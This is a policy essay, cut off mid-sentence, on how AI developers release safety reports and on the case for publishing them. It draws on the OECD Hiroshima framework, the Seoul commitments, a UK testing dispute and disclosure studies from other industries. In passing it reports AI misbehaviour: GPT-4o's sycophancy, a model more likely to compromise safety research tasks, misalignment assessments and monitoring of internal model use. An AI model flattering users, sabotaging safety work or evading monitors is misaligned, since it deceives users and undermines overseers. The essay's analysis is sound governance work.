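# Publishing individual AI developers' safety and governance reports, and the case for keeping them confidential

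## What AI developers report, and the four ways a report can be released

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write a lot about the safety of their models, including which dangers they test for, what the tests found, who in the company can hold back a launch, and what happened when a safeguard failed. They publish some of these reports in full on their websites and give others only to a government office or an outside evaluator. Other reports reach the public with passages removed, or combined with other companies' answers so that readers can't tell which company wrote what.

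Anyone deciding how to release a report needs to know what kind of document it is and who could read it.

### The kinds of report

A safety framework is a standing document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has chapters on the company's safety roadmap, its risk reports, how it publishes and redacts those reports, and how it selects outside reviewers, plus an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, so anyone who holds the company to its framework needs to know which version applied at the time.

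Developers publish a system card with a model to report the model's test results and safeguards. An early example, OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4, covers the kinds of harm that OpenAI and outside experts tested for. It also shows answers from an early version of the model alongside answers from the launched version.

A risk report is a company's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose, including models used only inside the company. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) runs to more than sixty pages. It argues through eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The claims are followed by a list of limitations, a review in which Anthropic's own model, Claude, evaluates the assessment,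 and an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of models. The chapter also has a note on unreleased models, and one heading identifies a system only as "Model 2". Because the argument comes in steps, a critic can accept the test results and still reject the conclusion, which is harder to do with a system card.

An incident report describes one event in which a model or its safeguards failed or nearly failed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its report on the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that the company had launched the update anyway because test results and trial users' reactions looked good.

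The last kind is the governance questionnaire, a fixed list of questions about how a whole company manages AI risk. The main example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, administers the framework. Its first public version had 39 questions in seven sections. Typical questions in the trial version, OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), cover at what points a company evaluates its systems, whether it tests in secure environments, and whether it offers incentives to people who disclose vulnerabilities. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a bird's-eye view of an institution, unlike documents about one dataset or one model.

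These documents differ widely in how much sensitive information they contain. A company can describe its ethics committee publicly with little downside. A risk report, however, may rely on measurements of models that nobody outside the company has seen, and an incident report may describe a weakness that still exists. A release rule that works for a questionnaire may therefore be a poor fit for a risk report.

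### The four forms of release

An *attributed publication in full* makes the whole report public under the company's name. An *attributed publication with redactions* also names the company, but the company or someone else has removed passages from the public version, and the full report exists elsewhere. A *confidential filing* goes to a regulator, legislature or evaluator on condition that the recipient does not release it. A *pooled summary* merges several companies' reports into one document without showing which company reported what.

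| Form of release | What the public and competitors can read | What a regulator or evaluator can read |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed publication in full | The whole report, with the company's name | The same |
| Attributed publication with redactions | The report minus the removed passages, with the company's name | The full report, if the company shares it |
| Confidential filing | Nothing from the report | The whole report, if they are the recipient |
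| Pooled summary | Merged findings, with no company attached to any of them | Each company's report, if they compile the summary; otherwise only the summary |

One report can take two of these forms at once, a redacted publication and a confidential filing. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report. It gave the private version, along with extensive other non-public data, to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

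Redactions vary in how much readers can learn about what was removed. The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy includes the line "[Appendix redacted]", which shows that an appendix is missing and roughly where it was, but not its subject. A redaction statement provides more information. It is a published note on whether anyone removed material, who did so, and whether the conclusions depend on what was removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) includes such a note. It discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, and that Anthropic cut nothing, which readers could not otherwise have known.

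The table leaves out disclosure to clients. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses often share this sort of information only with their clients, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. As with a confidential filing, the public can't see the material, but in this case no official has read it either.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The most developed voluntary scheme uses attributed publication in full, and it got there by way of confidential answers and a pooled summary.

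In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted a policy package that included a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code has eleven actions, from identifying risks to publishing reports on what a system can and cannot do. The code wasn't binding, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to see whether companies were following it. A task force of 17 organisations informed the design, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

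The OECD piloted a draft questionnaire with twenty organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, closing the pilot on 6 September. G7 members decided to keep the answers confidential. OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) explains that this encouraged candid input and spared participants worry about sensitive information. The same document warns that answers to the actual questionnaire would probably be public, and that companies should keep commercially confidential material out of them.

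That document is itself a pooled summary of participants' comments on the questionnaire. Fourteen participants found questions repetitive, thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine wanted definitions of terms such as "unreasonable risks". Six wanted to know more about how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of those six raised concerns about public disclosure of confidential or commercially sensitive information. Participants also asked for a choice of disclosure levels, including "aggregate results only".

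Four out of twenty is not much opposition, but its significance depends on who the four were. The twenty included consultancies, research institutes and start-ups as well as large technology companies. If the four were the frontier developers in the group, the finding means something quite different from what it means if they were small consultancies. The summary names none of the twenty, so nobody outside the process can tell.

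The G7 did not adopt the option of aggregate results. When the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025). The first reports were due on 15 April. MLex, a trade news service, reported that the uploads would be public and directly comparable. It also quoted Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, whose complaint was that a voluntary layer adds complexity for developers, not that the reports would be public.

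Business at OECD, the group that represents business at the OECD, did not object to publication either. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called the framework a promising potential tool for coherent global governance and welcomed a common format for sharing what companies do. It stressed that reporting is voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations".

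OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* describes researchers' interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations and a later meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Interviewees were often unsure how much to disclose. When the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, several participants at the meeting strongly objected that rankings would distort incentives and discourage companies from taking part. Bogen and colleagues suspect that a company may also resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in its practices relative to its peers.

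Some companies spoke in favor of publication. In the transcript of Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a January event at the Washington think tank, Amanda Craig of Microsoft argued that a company's internal work on good practice will have limited value for everyone else "if it doesn't get out into the universe". David Weller of Google gave a different reason for taking part: governments were writing divergent rules, and a common code might limit the fragmentation. Both companies had already filed reports, so their views don't represent those of companies that stayed out. Still, during the design period and the first year, companies worried about confidential content and league tables, but hardly anyone on the public record opposed publication itself. I think this was because companies could choose what went into their reports.

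The first round produced 19 reports, which OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists by name, and the total for 2025 was 25. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had submitted a report. Meta and Mistral AI, both members, filed nothing in 2025.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), the new questionnaire is simpler, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that train models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The accompanying press release, OECD (2026), emphasises small and medium-sized enterprises. By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports dated 2026, 31 of them on 2 October. The list includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the Paris transport operator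 RATP and a Korean preparatory school, so a rise in the number of reports is weak evidence that frontier developers have become more open.

The OECD publishes every answer in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, and does not review, screen, verify or redact anything beforehand. Organisations must leave out confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive information, and they alone are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit.

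Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff checked that an organisation came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links. They could ask for supporting information that would stay private, and could remove an organisation from the list if its answers proved inaccurate or its conduct did not match them. But staff did not assess the substance of a report, so somebody else would presumably have to notice such problems first.

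"In full" here means everything the company submitted to the OECD. The company decides what to leave out before it submits, and readers can't see from the published report that anything is missing. In a redacted risk report, black bars or entries in the contents list at least show readers that there is more to ask for.

### The exception in the Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) record that more companies signed later.

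In paragraph VII of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

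The wording can be read in two ways. Either any increase in risk justifies withholding information and only commercial secrets have to pass the proportionality test, or both grounds have to pass it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, leans towards the first reading, arguing that the full information should go only to trusted actors where full disclosure could increase risk, while commercial sensitivity has to be weighed against the benefit to society.

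Belfield applies the clause to what a company knows before it trains a model. On security, a company could tell the public whether its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and give its government the details of its physical, personnel and computer defences. It is harder to decide whether to publish training dates, which would help schools, job centres and government testers prepare but would also let competitors adjust their release plans. Belfield does not settle how to weigh these effects, and paragraph VII does not assign the decision to anyone, so in practice it falls to the company.

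A company that follows the Seoul commitments should pass sensitive material to someone trustworthy, whereas one that fills in the Hiroshima questionnaire omits it unless the OECD asks for more. Paragraph VII does not require anyone to tell the public that something is missing. Both schemes are voluntary, but California and the European Union already require some reporting by law, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027.

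Companies and governments give three main reasons for withholding information. The first is that publishing it would help competitors. Anthropic, for example, said its cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The second is that published details could endanger the public by helping someone misuse a model, steal it or get around its safeguards. The third is that companies would be less candid, because people write more guardedly when they expect outsiders to read the result.

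## What publication adds to a report given only to a regulator

A regulator that has the full report knows more than anyone who reads a redacted public copy. The case for attributed publication therefore depends on what everyone else would do with the report, including scientists, customers, journalists, the company's own staff, rival developers and officials in other governments. If none of them would do anything useful with it, a confidential filing would be enough and would avoid any risks of publication.

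Advocates of publication expect readers outside the regulator to use these reports for several purposes, and a report can be good for one purpose and useless for another. A two-page summary is enough to hold a company to a promise, but it has too little detail for anyone to find a mistake in an experiment.

### Outside experts find errors

The measurements in a risk report and the argument built on them can both be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gives the fullest case for letting outsiders check both in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

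Cotra thinks the current talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of those claims are too general to prove or disprove. The field lacks evidence, and Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of it as they can, so that a scientist can read a report and disagree with its conclusion on the merits. Scientists outside the industry also have different incentives. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development.

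Publication also lets people judge the evaluators and regulators who review AI companies. Cotra points out that if an evaluator spends a month inside a company and publishes only a one-line verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. The same goes for a government office that reads a confidential filing and announces only that it is satisfied. Cotra offers METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a partial example of a report that readers can assess for themselves. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

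All of this depends on the report containing evidence that could count against the company. Ryan Greenblatt addressed this problem in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published in 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt would rather have companies compile the evidence on both sides than write a safety case, which is a company's argument that its model is safe. The compiled evidence would cover incidents, mistakes, broken commitments, interviews with employees about the risks, and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The report would not need to state how high the risk is.

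Greenblatt's reason is partly psychological. Researchers who have to write a safety case will spend their time looking for reasons to think the model is safe. They would also face pressure to make the case look as good as possible, because the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed.

Greenblatt sets out a serious objection, which is that the burden of proof should be on the developer. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that makes them look bad. The public finding "this company cannot show that its model is safe" then sounds like a reason to pause, whereas "there is no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like a reason to carry on. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and doubts that a bad safety case would move anybody to strong action. His compromise is to let companies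 include a safety case in the report and have others criticise it there. A commenter under the post doubted that the choice of label would much change what researchers write.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report only partly fits Greenblatt's description. Its misalignment chapter argues that expected harm is low, which makes it closer to a safety case than its name suggests. A sceptical reader has to find the evidence of danger in a chapter that argues for the opposite conclusion. That is one reason Greenblatt also wants outside reviewers with no ties to the company to comment publicly, under their own names, on the evidence and on anything the company cuts under its redaction policy.

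### Readers compare companies and hold them to their promises

Publishing reports with companies' names attached can help a hospital choose between two suppliers, or help an engineer choose between two employers. A regulator can compare companies if they all file with it, but it cannot use confidential filings to help others make these choices. Companies seem to expect public comparisons to have effects, since the objections to scoring the Hiroshima reports would make little sense if nobody was going to act on the scores.

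Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues for a legal duty to publish, mainly so that the public and policymakers could compare developers and tell responsible ones from irresponsible ones, among other reasons. Under the proposal, the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework on their own websites, certify that they are complying with it, and publish a system card at each launch. They could redact sensitive material from both documents. Smaller companies would be exempt. Anthropic's examples of a cutoff are annual revenue of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion on research or capital.

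The proposal also makes it illegal for a company to lie about whether it is following its framework. This rule relies on employees to report violations. Suppose a framework promises a certain test before every launch, and an engineer notices that the company skipped it. Whistleblower law may not protect an engineer who reports only a broken voluntary promise. But if the company certified that it was complying, the rule makes that false statement illegal, so existing whistleblower protections apply.

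A ban on false statements could also cover confidential filings, but employees can only spot a false statement if they know what the company promised. Every employee can read a public framework, while only a handful of people in the legal and policy teams may ever see a document filed with a regulator. Publication therefore makes thousands of employees potential witnesses, and I would guess that this matters more than how many outsiders read the report.

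Anthropic has an interest in its proposal, because a law that requires what a company already does creates little new work for that company. It had already published a framework and system cards when it made the proposal, and it names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar policies. Anthropic is open about this overlap and presents it as an advantage, since a law would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful. It argues against stricter government standards because, it says, evaluation methods go out of date within months. In its view, published frameworks and system cards would give legislators the evidence to decide whether they need to go further.

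Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls companies' current safety policies "extremely weak and vague", so a company could comply fully with its own policy and still run large risks. Companies also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did several times in the first half of 2026. Publication can't prevent these changes, but it lets readers compare versions and see which commitments were removed.

### Other developers copy good practice

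Companies learn safety techniques from each other mostly through public documents. Cotra reports often talking to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how those companies handle practical problems such as alignment training or monitoring. Sharing the same details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. People have tried to set up private sharing of evidence between companies, but Cotra says this is very hard in practice.

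If a regulator were the only reader, it would have to spot a useful technique, get permission to pass it on, and explain it well enough for another company's engineers to rebuild it. This is possible, but it adds a middleman who knows less about the technique than either company.

How much developers copy from each other's reports is less clear. Cotra adds that the public documents seldom give enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. A company that wants to learn from a competitor's monitoring system needs to know how it was built, what it missed and how often it raised false alarms, not only that it exists. The evidence is one well-placed person's account of conversations, so it supports the claim that developers read each other's reports better than the claim that they change what they do as a result.

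### Others step in when a regulator is weak

Regulators can be understaffed, too friendly with the industry they oversee, or forbidden to act on what they know. When only the regulator has the report, nobody else can make up for these weaknesses.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw that lesson from history in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and the group of academics and policy researchers published it in June 2025. They see an AI industry that has not settled on norms of transparency and remains opaque in important areas. They recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to standards set by policymakers, outside evaluators check it, and the law protects whistleblowers. They also recommend a system for reporting harms after a model's release. They do not argue for or against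 any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues' main example is tobacco. By the 1950s, robust evidence showed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about this evidence, while research they funded in private pointed to the same dangers. When Congress required a warning in 1966, the companies lobbied successfully for a single mild line on the packet. Some states wanted to go further, and South Dakota legislators considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on packets, but weaker federal rules overrode state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when a company knows privately of a risk and hides its research, both consumers and regulation suffer. They make a similar argument about energy companies, whose internal research documented the risks of climate change. Independent assessment, they argue, could have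 given policymakers better evidence to act on.

They add that they do not think AI companies have the same motives, and that many AI companies have asked for transparency themselves. The comparison is also limited because tobacco companies published a great deal, much of it misleading. A 1954 rule that only required each manufacturer to publish an annual safety report might have produced more misleading material. Access to the internal research would have helped, as would independent scientists with enough money and data to be heard over the companies. The history therefore supports publishing evidence that others can check much more than it supports publishing whatever a company chooses to write about itself.

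The smoking case shows why reporting only to a regulator is not enough. Legislators in South Dakota, doctors and smokers all had decisions to make, and a confidential filing with a federal agency would not have helped any of them.

### Britain's testers lose access to a model

In September 2026 something similar happened to the British government, which had no power to demand what it wanted to see. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests frontier models before release with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make them. In April 2026 the institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. When testers told it to attack and gave it network access, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three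 of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

Anthropic gave little explanation. In its launch post, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Readers could learn from this who had the model, but not who had decided to limit access or why. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company and replied that the institute continued to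 work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

Three weeks later, on 24 September, Politico published a fuller explanation. It reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the models came from American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies had launched more models on 22 September, and according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

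The official's account fits earlier reporting on Mythos. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources claimed in August that the companies' lists of approved partners now needed government approval, although the White House called participation voluntary. The account fits less well with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute tested before its release in the same week as Mythos 5.1. Either the American checks on Astra had already finished, or the White House did not apply its policy evenly.

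Britain regained access in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and the first report of the reversal. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks. They also note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and would need legislation to get one. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. When a reporter pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

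The institute lost access to a model rather than a report, and published documents would not have let British officials test Mythos 5.1. They would only have provided the company's own account of it. But a confidential filing to a foreign government depends on the same goodwill as access to a model, and the episode shows that this goodwill can end for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct. A published report avoids this problem because the British government can read it on the same day as everyone else.

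A legal duty to submit models would also fix part of the problem, and some critics concluded that one was needed. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", as The Next Web reported. Still, a British law would not have removed the pressure from Washington, and American companies would have faced incompatible instructions from two governments.

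The public also had less independent evidence to read before launch, because the institute had published its own findings on Mythos Preview but couldn't test the successor. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Meanwhile, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) observed that the US administration had declined to publish the AI security framework under which it was reviewing models. For those few weeks, outsiders could not read the rules for the main government check on the most capable American models.

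### Whether publishing named companies' records changes conduct

AI data can't yet show whether companies behave differently when they publish, because there are too few frontier developers and they have been publishing for too short a time. Economists have studied the question in other industries, and some of the effects they found are large.

The closest match to the choice between filing and publishing comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. OSHA's own inspectors had already collected the information, so the press releases added only publicity. OSHA generally issued a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, usually $40,000. Whether a fine lands slightly above or slightly below the cutoff is close to chance, so Matthew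 Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what happened around the workplaces on either side of it.

After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers were worried about how their workers would respond.

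This is strong evidence that publicity can add something to enforcement, but the publicity concerned a violation for which a government inspector had already set a penalty, and local newspapers could report it in a sentence. The 73 percent also applies to neighbours in the same industry, which had reason to fear that they would be next. It doesn't follow that a company becomes safer by publishing a long document about itself.

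Evidence from mining suggests that it matters where a safety record appears. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US stock market regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already look up those records on a government website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines covered by this requirement with mines that were not. Citations by inspectors fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent in the covered mines relative to the others. The extra safety seems to have lowered labour productivity, which fell by about 0.9 percent.

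The study's comparison is less clean than Johnson's. Listed companies differ from private ones, and the law followed an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine, so listed owners might have come under more pressure even without the new rule. Christensen and colleagues checked for such explanations and still attribute the change to the wider spread of the information, with investors' reactions as a likely channel. If they are right, a report on a company's website may have much less effect than the same report in a place where investors have to look at it.

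In both of these cases government inspectors supplied much of the data. The Toxics Release Inventory is more like AI reporting, because the companies produce the figures. Since the late 1980s US factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the results by factory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the first publication in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

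The theory of public accountability predicts this result, but the evidence has two problems. Companies that start with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat anyway, and these companies estimated their own emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors and found that large drops in reported emissions did not always appear in the readings, so some of the reported improvement was not real.

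Hospital report cards created a worse problem by giving surgeons a reason to avoid the riskiest patients. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent in three years, according to Hannan and colleagues (1994). But the adjustment could not capture everything a surgeon sees in a patient, so a surgeon could improve the published figure by turning away the riskiest cases.

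Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in national records of older patients covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. They compared the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards. They followed all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, because a study of surgical patients alone would miss the people surgeons turned away. They found that surgeons and hospitals did shift towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues limit this conclusion to the short run and to report cards of this design.

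In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63 percent of heart surgeons also said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The settings differ most in who produced the numbers and who could make a company pay for bad ones.

| What readers saw | Who produced the record | What readers could count | Who could react |
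|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases (Johnson) | Government inspectors | Violations and fines | Workers, local press |
| Mine-safety records (Christensen and colleagues) | Inspectors and mine operators | Citations and injuries | Investors |
| Toxics Release Inventory (Konar and Cohen) | The companies | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, neighbours |
| Bypass surgery report cards (Dranove and colleagues) | State agencies, from hospital records | Deaths, adjusted for illness | Patients, referring doctors |
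| AI safety reports | The companies, sometimes with outside reviewers | Test scores and known incidents | Customers, investors, staff, legislators |

AI reports have few countable outcomes. A mine has injuries every year, and a reader can see whether the number rises or falls. The catastrophes that AI risk reports cover have not happened, so readers must rely on test scores, and each company chooses its own tests. AI companies also have no routine inspectors. The British institute and METR do some inspection, but the institute depends on companies' consent, and Anthropic kept the right to veto publication when METR reviewed its misalignment assessment.

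AI developers also face little local pressure. People who live next to a chemical plant know which plant puts them at risk and have a reason to complain about it, but the people at risk from a frontier model are spread over the whole world.

Staff may be a partial substitute. Johnson's results suggest that workers were the people employers feared, and skilled AI researchers are harder to replace than most workers. Some respond in public. Jones reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, a former employer, "is acting with responsibility". Coxon didn't need a published report to form that opinion, but one would matter more to people deciding whether to join.

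AI companies could easily behave as the surgeons did. A company can improve its published record by choosing tests that its model will pass, or by not running the test most likely to give an alarming answer. It can also train the model on something close to the test, which is the worry behind Cotra's remark about benchmarks. The bypass study suggests looking for the cases that never entered the statistics, which in an AI report would be the tests a company considered but did not run and the models it left out.

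Together, the four studies make it plausible that publication changes conduct when a report contains specific facts that someone else can check. An incident report or a statement on whether a company finished a promised test before launch can meet that standard. The studies give little reason to expect much effect from publishing a general argument that risk is low.

### Who reads these reports

One objection to publication is that hardly anyone can use such a report. The long misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report requires readers to know how companies train and monitor models. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies need to decide whom a report is for, because investors, governments, campaigners and AI researchers need different information for different decisions. An AI system's benchmark scores may help a researcher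 or a customer, but they are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so both have a stake in better-designed corporate reports, but their observation is hard to dispute.

A published report can have wide effects even if few people read it, as long as some of those readers understand it and have an audience of their own. Few workers read OSHA's press releases. They learned what was in them from the local paper, or from someone who had read it. Likewise, most shareholders never open the safety section of a mining company's financial report, and rely on analysts and fund managers to read it for them.

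Outside researchers do read published AI reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines Anthropic's card for two of its 2026 models. It compares the card with OpenAI's and Google's and finds that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training and so gets inflated scores. It also highlights the British institute's finding, included in the card, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's publication of the card thus gave outside researchers a government's test result, which they explained to a wider audience.

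Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, goes through new system cards section by section. One heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his post on an Anthropic system card, reads "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". The criticism may or may not be fair to Anthropic, but any reader can look up the passage in dispute. If Anthropic had sent the card only to a regulator, Mowshowitz could not have written the post, and Anthropic's defenders could not have answered it.

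Both examples counter the objection that nobody outside the companies can use these documents, though neither shows that a company changed anything as a result. Specialist readers also need more detail than a general audience does, including the test conditions, the failure rates and how a safeguard works. A competitor would read those passages most closely.

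## When a company says publication would help its competitors

A rival developer can learn a lot from a safety report. To explain why its model is hard to misuse, a company may describe how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. To show that it tests often enough, it may report how much computing power it used between tests. A risk report can reveal what an unreleased model will do. A candid report may also mention approaches that failed, which saves a competitor months of trying them.

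Copying research costs much less than doing it. The argument for secrecy is that a company will do less research, including research on safety, if it expects to earn less because rivals will copy the results. If that is right, publication hurts the public as well as the company.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines which facts about a company's internal models would be sensitive. If a company explains how its internal models are related to its public ones, competitors may learn of a new training run long before the launch. They could infer something about its research strategy from the share of computing power that goes to internal work, and a list of the tasks that internal models perform could give them new ideas. Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these problems by publishing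 later or in summary, or by giving the details only to evaluators and regulators.

Companies may also have worse reasons for secrecy. A partly speculative forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests that a developer could hold back safety research to look like the only safe company, or to be ahead when regulation tightens. The developer could also hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. The post attributes most unpublished safety work to more ordinary causes, such as lack of time. But when the secret is a safety technique, publishing it would help competitors by making their models safer, which is good for everyone else.

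### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, companies cannot gain by staying silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the result with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will then assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest, so every silent student above 2.9 does better by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average among those still silent falls to 2.45, and more students reveal theirs. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from revealing a grade. By the same logic, readers should assume the worst about a developer that won't publish a test result.

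The result depends on disclosure being free. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost, which could be the profit a company loses when competitors read its news. The company knows how good its news is, investors value the company at what they expect the news to be, and anything it discloses is true. It discloses only if its news is at or above a threshold T, which satisfies

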